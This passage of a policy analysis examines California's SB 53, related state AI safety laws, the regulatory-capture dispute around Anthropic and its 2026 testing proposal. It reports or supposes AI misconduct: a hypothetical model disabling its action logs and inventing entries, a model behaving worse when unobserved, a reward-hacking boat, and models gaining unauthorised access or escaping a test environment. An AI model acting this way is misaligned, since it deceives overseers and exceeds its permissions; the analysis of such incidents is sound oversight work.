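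- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so the embarrassment would matter more than the fine to a company of Anthropic's size.

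Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model that includes facts such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a laboratory with an enormous computing budget but little revenue has little reason to fear breaking these rules.

### An incident from discovery to report

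Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to write its own software. On 1 March, an engineer finds that the model has been switching off the program that logs its actions and filling the gaps in the log with invented entries.

Nobody has been hurt, and most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. This model was doing ordinary work, not taking such a test, so the developer has to decide whether its behaviour shows a material increase in that risk.

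If the developer decides that it has, it must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. On the state's form, the developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. If the model had also broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

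The office must review the report and may share it with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Journalists cannot obtain it under California's public records law. The public will learn of the incident only from the office's annual summary, which combines and anonymises cases.

The managers might instead decide that catastrophic risk has not materially increased, and report nothing. SB 53 then protects the engineer if she warns the Attorney General or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger, but only if she is responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. In that role, she can also report anonymously through an internal channel, and the company must send her monthly updates. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without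 the warning.

An ordinary programmer would have to rely on older state law, which protects employees who report a violation but not those who warn of a danger that breaks no rule. The new provisions would not protect a contractor hired to test the model. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who gained real rights, but it fairly describes the position of contractors, who often do the testing.

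The definition of an incident has another large gap. A developer would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if no one was hurt. Anthropic had told senators in 2023 that protecting models from theft was among the government's most urgent tasks.

### What the bill lost on the way

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It still preferred a federal law, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It mainly argued that as models became more powerful, developers would have more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a legal duty would prevent this. The company also said that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals were already doing. The bill therefore required little change from Anthropic, and was more useful for preventing developers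 from cutting back than for improving the best developers' practices.

No other frontier developer appeared on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of registered supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, they called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, asked for 60 days to correct violations and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential summaries.

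They also complained that the bill covered too few companies. DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build a powerful model, and Newsom's experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The objection has merit, because a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer, and it applies equally to Anthropic's proposal.

By then the bill had become much weaker. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee wrote that the changes addressed "opposition concerns".

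| | Before the late amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updating who is covered | The Attorney General could issue regulations | The Department of Technology advises the legislature every year |
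| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not covered by the new protections |

Removing the audit requirement weakened SB 53 the most. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, auditors would have checked whether developers were following their own frameworks, and the 2030 start date gave the young auditing industry time to grow. Without auditors, the Attorney General has to learn of a breach from the developer, an employee or an outsider who happens to discover it.

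In its endorsement, Anthropic worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored. The bill had just lost a provision that would have let the Attorney General update its definitions. Collingridge advised keeping decisions about new technologies easy to correct, and by that standard the loss matters a good deal, since only a new act of the legislature can now change an outdated definition.

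The Senate gave the bill final approval, 29 to 8, on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some safety advocates have since called the law weak and diluted and blamed Anthropic for supporting it. In the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei replies that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53. He says the bill's author then had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral or supportive.

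The committee's account of the amendments supports what he says about compromise. His claim about the draft is harder to assess because he does not say what it contained. Anthropic's published proposal did not include audits or incident reports, so the enacted law is stronger on incidents than what the company publicly requested. Anthropic may have asked for more in private, but if it wanted audits in 2025, it could have said so when it listed the bill's shortcomings.

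### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill that Alex Bores co-wrote, before California finished SB 53. The two bills covered similar dangers, but New York's gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident, protected contractors as well as employees, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to her office, the final version lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

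In the invented case, New York would expect a report by 4 March, twelve days before California would. New York's law also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office is probably the more useful addition, because its staff can read the frameworks, compare them and ask questions before anything goes wrong. California gave the incident reports to an agency that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes.

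Illinois followed with SB 315. Amodei calls it the strongest law in the country and says Anthropic played a key role in its passage, though he does not say which provisions make it stronger. He also credits SB 53 with making it possible to push for tougher bills elsewhere.

One of those bills, a Massachusetts Senate proposal, would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models. It goes further than the audits that California dropped, which would have checked only whether a developer was keeping its own promises. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. This open break with its rivals over outside scrutiny gives Amodei's account some support.

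### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by ability. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond what the law requires.

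Keeping two documents lets Anthropic describe its ambitions in one and its legal obligations in the other. This is a natural reaction to a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises, but it may leave the state unable to enforce the more ambitious ones. The ban on misleading statements still applies to both documents. Anthropic wrote that the law prevents developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", which is accurate because a developer can still weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within a month.

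There is little evidence about enforcement. The Attorney General can obtain a penalty only through a lawsuit, which would be public, and none was known by early December 2026. The first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had few incidents or have reported few. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Under SB 53 a developer has to report such an event only if someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic or the model has deceived the developer in a way that materially raises the risk. Events that would give the early warning disclosure is supposed to provide could therefore go unreported.

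Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from a risk management system that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted areas. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its treatment of the criterion was exemplary. Two researchers shared the first round of scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency.

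| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

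These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The 51% is the most useful figure because a developer could reach it just by copying what its competitors already promise. For Anthropic, the researchers scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive than the compliance framework. The 34% is therefore probably too high for the compliance framework, which is the document California can enforce.

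Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This is a serious problem for SB 53, because a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would violate a framework. The law may encourage vagueness, since a developer that promises to pause at a specific threshold takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

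The law is more effective where it imposes its own requirements. In 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A large developer that did the same today would break the law, whatever it had promised.

### What the developer does not know

A disclosure law could have made the tobacco companies admit that cigarettes caused cancer, because they knew it. The developer of a misaligned model may not know that it is misaligned, and so may have nothing to disclose. If the model passes its tests, the developer will publish those results in good faith, and SB 53 excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so it never starts for an incident that goes undiscovered.

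Anthropic found that a test model behaved worse when it believed it was unobserved, which suggests that a deceptive model could recognise safety tests and behave well during them. Its transparency report could then be as reassuring as a safe model's. All twelve of the developers' frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on committing to search for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and their measures against loss of control were mostly research plans.

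Disclosure can still help indirectly. When a developer publishes its methods, outside researchers can look for flaws in them and try them on other models. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, also worked on its rivals' models. A user may also notice something the developer missed. SB 53 lets the public report incidents to the state, though officials do not have to review the reports. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, which may not give researchers enough detail to find flaws.

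Independent testers with access to a model are more likely to catch problems its developer missed, because they do not necessarily share the developer's assumptions or interest in a good result. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved such testers, but does not require them to involve any.

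## October 2025: the White House accusation of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of frightening the public to win regulation that would help its business. Critics on the right and the left have repeated versions of this charge ever since.

### A week of posts

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given in Berkeley. He compared people living with AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. Clark wrote that people who look closely at AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was "deeply afraid".

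Clark cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, which had found stronger signs that the model was aware of its situation. He also noted that AI tools were writing useful parts of the software that would train their successors, and that developers still struggled to make a system pursue what they wanted. His example was a boat-racing game from 2016, in which an AI system kept driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire because this earned more points than finishing the race. He added that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

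His policy requests were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, users' mental health and misaligned behaviour. A suspicious reader would have paused at his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

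Others soon joined in, and Nolan (2025) collected their posts in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who owns its competitor xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word. In a later post, reported by 404 Media, Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke" AI through Democratic states. He denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had just approved Claude for government use.

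Amodei answered on 21 October without naming Sacks or using the phrase "regulatory capture". In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he listed the company's government work, including a $200 million defence agreement, and praised remarks by Vice President JD Vance. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He wrote that the bill exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Claude less politically biased than most competing models. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) treated the statement as peacemaking, which seems right, since it contains almost none of Clark's fear.

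Sacks had made three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that Anthropic's fear was a tactic, that the rules it wanted would help it and hurt start-ups, and that it had caused the growth of state AI laws.

### What economists mean by capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, whereas people had generally assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can do things for companies that they cannot legally do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. Each company gains enough to have good reason to lobby, while the cost is spread over millions of customers, few of whom will ever notice it.

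One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to control air routes and fares between states. He noted that the board had never allowed a new trunk airline, or big national carrier. A Senate inquiry later found that the board had granted none of the 79 applications to enter the business between 1950 and 1974. The board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares with and without its control. In the 1960s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as a similar trip between north-eastern states. Most of the established airlines fought to keep the system until Congress dismantled it in 1978.

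SB 53 fits this case poorly. It doesn't give any official the power to keep a company out of the market, and it doesn't control prices. The big companies' trade groups also opposed it, which they would be very unlikely to do if the industry wanted protection from start-ups.

A company can gain from a law that the rest of its industry opposes if complying costs the others more. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it already published a safety framework and system cards. xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card a few months earlier. If SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage over anyone, it was probably over xAI, whose owner could easily afford to comply.

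### The founders' fears before Claude

Anthropic released its first product, Claude, in March 2023. By then its founders had been writing about the dangers of AI for almost seven years. In June 2016 Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents that AI systems might cause by pursuing badly specified goals. Clark and Amodei published the story of the burning boat that December at OpenAI, then a non-profit with nothing to sell. Both also contributed to a 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI.

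These writings make it very unlikely that the founders invented the fear to sell Claude. They don't prove that the founders judge danger well, and one episode suggests that the founders can overestimate it. In February 2019 OpenAI, where both men still worked, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Critics accused OpenAI of using fear as publicity, as Sacks later accused Anthropic. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

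A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back partly to avoid speeding up a race. It may have lost the consumer market as a result. In his statement, Amodei said Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue by doing so. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and wants limits on their access to chips. By October 2025 it was also quarrelling with the US government, one of its customers, when a company that cared only about sales would have kept quieter. In a passage translated by 凤凰网, Amodei says that Anthropic's campaign for regulation partly explains the hostility it has met from parts of the government.

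Sacks could make the weaker claim that Anthropic's fear is real but that the company exaggerates it in public. Clark's essay gives this some support. He wrote of the latest model, "I am sure it is coming to life", when his evidence was that it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. That finding matters a great deal for safety testing, as Anthropic's own experiments show, and Clark could have reported it without the dramatic language. But his claim that the model is coming to life is strange marketing, since few businesses want to buy a model described as alive.

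Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that dismissing safety talk as a commercial tactic is a "convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster. It lets them avoid arguing about the danger itself. If Clark was right that developers can't fully explain or predict their systems, his motives for saying so don't matter.

### Who pays for the rules

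SB 53 doesn't apply to most start-ups, because it covers only companies that train frontier models and most start-ups build products on models that others have trained. Amodei's account of the exemption is accurate but flattering to Anthropic, because the company suggested a revenue cut-off of only $100 million in July 2025, and the final figure was $500 million.

Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue, which is the usual way regulation favours large firms. Suppose that writing the framework, the reports and the incident procedures takes a dozen staff and some lawyers, at $5 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), so it would spend less than 0.01%.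 This advantage is too small to matter much here, because a company that can pay for frontier training can also pay for compliance, and the need for chips and electricity keeps out far more competitors.

Amodei also replied that Anthropic would be foolish to hurt start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That reason applies only to start-ups that build on Claude. Those that train their own models or adapt free ones are competitors, and a company can want few competitors even if it wants many customers.

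Rules can also change after they pass. More companies reach a fixed computing threshold every year as chips improve, and a legislature could cite DeepSeek as a reason to lower the revenue threshold. Binding tests would burden companies more, because they cost more than documents and can delay a release. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that audits are fixed costs that a start-up can't afford. The column also assumes that an approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and keep start-ups out. Such a threshold would do the reverse at first, because only the largest models would need approval. The danger to competition would come later, when a growing company reached the threshold and had to pay for its first approval.

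Anthropic's interests are clearest in the dispute over open-weight models. A developer that sells access to a model can monitor its use, add filters and withdraw it, but can do none of these things once it has published the model's weights. Rules that depend on monitoring or recall are therefore hardest for developers of open models to meet, whatever their size. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, and free ones put pressure on its prices.

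In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days, Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, and Masnick replied in his headline that it just wanted "to ban everything that makes them good". Sacks also objected that month to calling Chinese open models stolen goods based on unproven allegations, because American companies build on them, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The coding start-up Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Amodei's reply about customers doesn't cover these start-ups.

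Amodei answered at length on X on 15 August, saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. For example, it wants stricter government tests for the most capable models than for those behind them. He also argued that open weights do little to spread power, since running a powerful model still takes an enormous number of chips. His claim about helping competitors is persuasive for developers well behind the frontier, but less so for the best open-weight models, which are only months behind and compete most directly with Anthropic. Still, anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a stricter rule for dangerous ones could be justified even if Anthropic profits from it. The rule would look like capture if it covered models that posed no unusual danger.

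Anthropic may also benefit in a way that harms nobody. In a podcast interview, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Clark said that business customers ask about safety much as car buyers ask about seat belts and accident rates, while ordinary consumers are more like teenagers who want a fast red car. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. A law that punishes developers for misleading statements about safety makes Anthropic's safety claims more believable, and may reassure a bank or hospital that had hesitated to buy AI. Rivals can earn the same trust by meeting the same standard. Stigler's theory doesn't cover this kind of benefit, because it concerns gains made at the expense of customers and excluded competitors.

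### Who wrote the state laws

Sacks's claim about the states was wrong as of October 2025. Most of the state AI bills that year covered subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, on which Anthropic had said little, and the company had lobbied to narrow SB 1047, the first big frontier bill. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had no official position and worried that the bill might endanger smaller companies. That worry fits poorly with the accusation that Anthropic was leading a plot against start-ups.

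SB 53 supports Sacks's accusation better, because it resembles Anthropic's proposal. But Newsom's expert group had recommended much the same thing, so Wiener would probably have written a disclosure bill anyway. Amodei has also said that Anthropic's support was not enough to pass SB 53.

Sacks's claim became more accurate after he made it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and he has since described the company's work on stronger bills in five other states. These accounts come from Anthropic, which has reason to take credit now that it wants to be seen as fighting for strong laws. But by the end of 2026 it was fair to call the company one of the main forces behind state laws on frontier safety. It was much less involved in the hundreds of other AI bills.

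### Sincere and self-interested

The strongest version of the critics' case allows that the fear may be sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state publicly, and the bootleggers gave quieter support. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped fund the campaign against state AI laws, applied the idea to AI in 2023. Anthropic is unusual because it could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

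Regulatory capture could happen without anyone at Anthropic lying, because its staff could honestly consider a dozen possible rules and decide that the ones the company already follows are the most sensible. Anthropic's record up to 2025 fits this suspicion rather well. It helped to weaken SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53 without asking legislators to restore the audits. Both choices had defensible reasons, but they were also convenient for the company.

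Gizmodo, in an article otherwise critical of Sacks's campaign, called regulatory capture a real concern in AI and recalled that technology companies had successfully lobbied in the early 2020s for state privacy laws they approved of. A weak law can help an industry by making a stronger one seem unnecessary. Some safety advocates suspect that SB 53 does this, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint that state laws were stifling start-ups. Amodei replies that SB 53 made stronger bills possible, and the Illinois law is some evidence for that.

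Capture can also work through people. An AI regulator would need experts who can test frontier models, and few of them work outside the companies. In September 2026 Sacks told Amodei to stop pretending that the evaluator METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson's column adds that some of Anthropic's early investors are also major donors to AI safety groups. The column gets some details wrong, including who led the company's first big funding round, and Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of it at his request, but its general point is sound. An agency could treat every company equally on paper and still share Anthropic's views, because the people who knew enough to work there had learned theirs in the same small community. Those views might be right, but expertise doesn't guarantee that a regulator will serve the public,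 and the Civil Aeronautics Board failed passengers even though airline executives had plenty of it.

Amodei says he took the theory of regulatory capture seriously. In the post translated by 凤凰网, he recalls reading about it in 2024 while deciding what to do about SB 1047. He concluded that capture was real in some industries but that critics' attempts to apply it to AI mostly made no sense. He concedes that Anthropic has biases, but also warns that positions based on experience releasing models can look self-serving. For example, a regulator that must justify its decisions in court sounds weaker than one with unlimited power to block models, but he expects it to be stricter in practice because it has to be more rigorous. He may be right, but a regulated company would also prefer that arrangement.

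### The charge in 2026

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but remained a senior science adviser to the president. He has conceded very little. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, he warned of a pattern of fear-based marketing but accepted that the concern about hacking was more legitimate. In August he again accused Amodei of regulatory capture on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic called this nonsense.

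Amodei replied in his post of 15 August that Silicon Valley treats regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that he also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because capability depends on computing resources that few companies can afford. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would hold the country back against China.

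Kahn thought the comparison helped Amodei. Big restaurant chains probably find hygiene rules easier to follow than small cafés do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners would prefer unregulated kitchens. This is a good answer to the idea that all regulation ends in monopoly. But only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even one competitor would matter.

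By then Anthropic was no longer alone in supporting outside oversight. Amodei and Sam Altman both backed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Amodei credited the idea to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The administration had also moved towards oversight, and Amodei wrote that he was very supportive of its reported plans to test frontier models before release. In September, after Amodei and Altman had backed a coordinated slowdown, Sacks told them to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel",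 and that product liability already disciplined them.

In his column, Erickson suspects Amodei of avoiding liability because it would cost Anthropic money. The company's record doesn't support this, since in 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely on liability. Sacks prefers product liability, which has the same weakness as Anthropic's proposal because damages cannot cover the largest disasters.

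The change of position among rival developers makes it harder to dismiss the danger as Anthropic's marketing. OpenAI gains nothing from repeating a competitor's sales pitch, and common rules reduce the advantage Anthropic had as the careful company. But the change also brings the situation closer to the one Stigler described. In 2025 a single developer wanted regulation and most of its industry opposed it, but a year later the leaders of the biggest developers were discussing with one another, and with the government, how to regulate the frontier AI that their own companies build.

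This worries people who don't share Sacks's politics. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's latest proposals outside his company. The FINRA model deserves particular suspicion because the firms FINRA regulates also pay for it and hold some of its board seats. An AI regulator built that way, with the power to delay a newcomer's model, would resemble the Civil Aeronautics Board much more than SB 53 does.

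## June 2026: the proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block models

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework, which proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models and a government power to block dangerous ones. In 2025 the company had asked lawmakers for little more than disclosure, but Amodei said one of its own models showed that this was no longer enough. Anthropic had been asking for an AI regulator for two months when David Sacks complained of a "DMV for AI" in August.

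### Claude Mythos Preview

*Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a general-purpose model that proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and sat in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human direction.

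Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published a technical account of the work. The company therefore did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is an outside check by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network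 had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would beat a well-defended system.

A newer version tested in May took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and it cut this to 4.7 months by February. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. GPT-5.5's result matters for policy because, if a competitor is only weeks behind, a company that holds back its model gives defenders little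 extra time.

### From hacking to the other dangers

Amodei had favoured disclosure while nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He wrote that Mythos Preview had made this clear for cyberattacks, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" biological risks.

Project Glasswing gives this inference some support. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability at coding and reasoning, which suggests that a dangerous skill can emerge as a by-product of ordinary progress. But this happens most easily in software, where a model can try an attack and see at once whether it worked, while making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, ingredients and time.

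A company's mistake could also do the most harm in biology, where Amodei notes that attackers have a much stronger advantage over defenders. Glasswing was possible because the model that finds a flaw can help repair it, and a repair can reach millions of computers in days. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly, so giving defenders a few weeks' head start would achieve much less.

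Mythos Preview is weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. A model that can break into networks would be harder to contain, but we can infer little from its skill about whether it would try to escape. An incident in July is more direct evidence. OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, although nobody had instructed them to, according to a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026). The victim was the AI company Hugging Face, and Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. The incident shows a dangerous action that no person chose, a month after Amodei said such risks might be close, but it doesn't show that the models had any lasting aim of their own.

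Amodei also left room for stricter rules later. He compared the models of mid-2026 to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wrote that later models might be more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon.

### Which developers the rules would cover

In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and might eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do.

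In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that Brad Carson of Public First Action helped to found, published a rival blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 FLOP on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters. Alder is a well-funded laboratory with hardly any products. Birch is a smaller company that has made one very large training run and publishes its models for anyone to download.

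| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $40 million | $120 million |
| Annual research and development | $1.4 billion | $600 million |
| Of which training | $90 million | $250 million |
| Under Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered |
| Under ARI's proposal | Not covered | Covered |
| Under California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with the lighter duties |

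Anthropic's spending test closes a gap in SB 53, which treats a laboratory with an enormous budget and little revenue as a small company. But Birch would have no duties under the proposal, even though it used almost seven times as much computing power as Alder. This is partly deliberate, because Amodei wants smaller competitors to have an advantage. It's still an odd result for a law about dangerous models, particularly since Birch cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

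### What a covered developer would have to do

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's 2025 proposal had also named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new list omits them and adds cyberattacks, which suggests that the company's priorities can change quickly.

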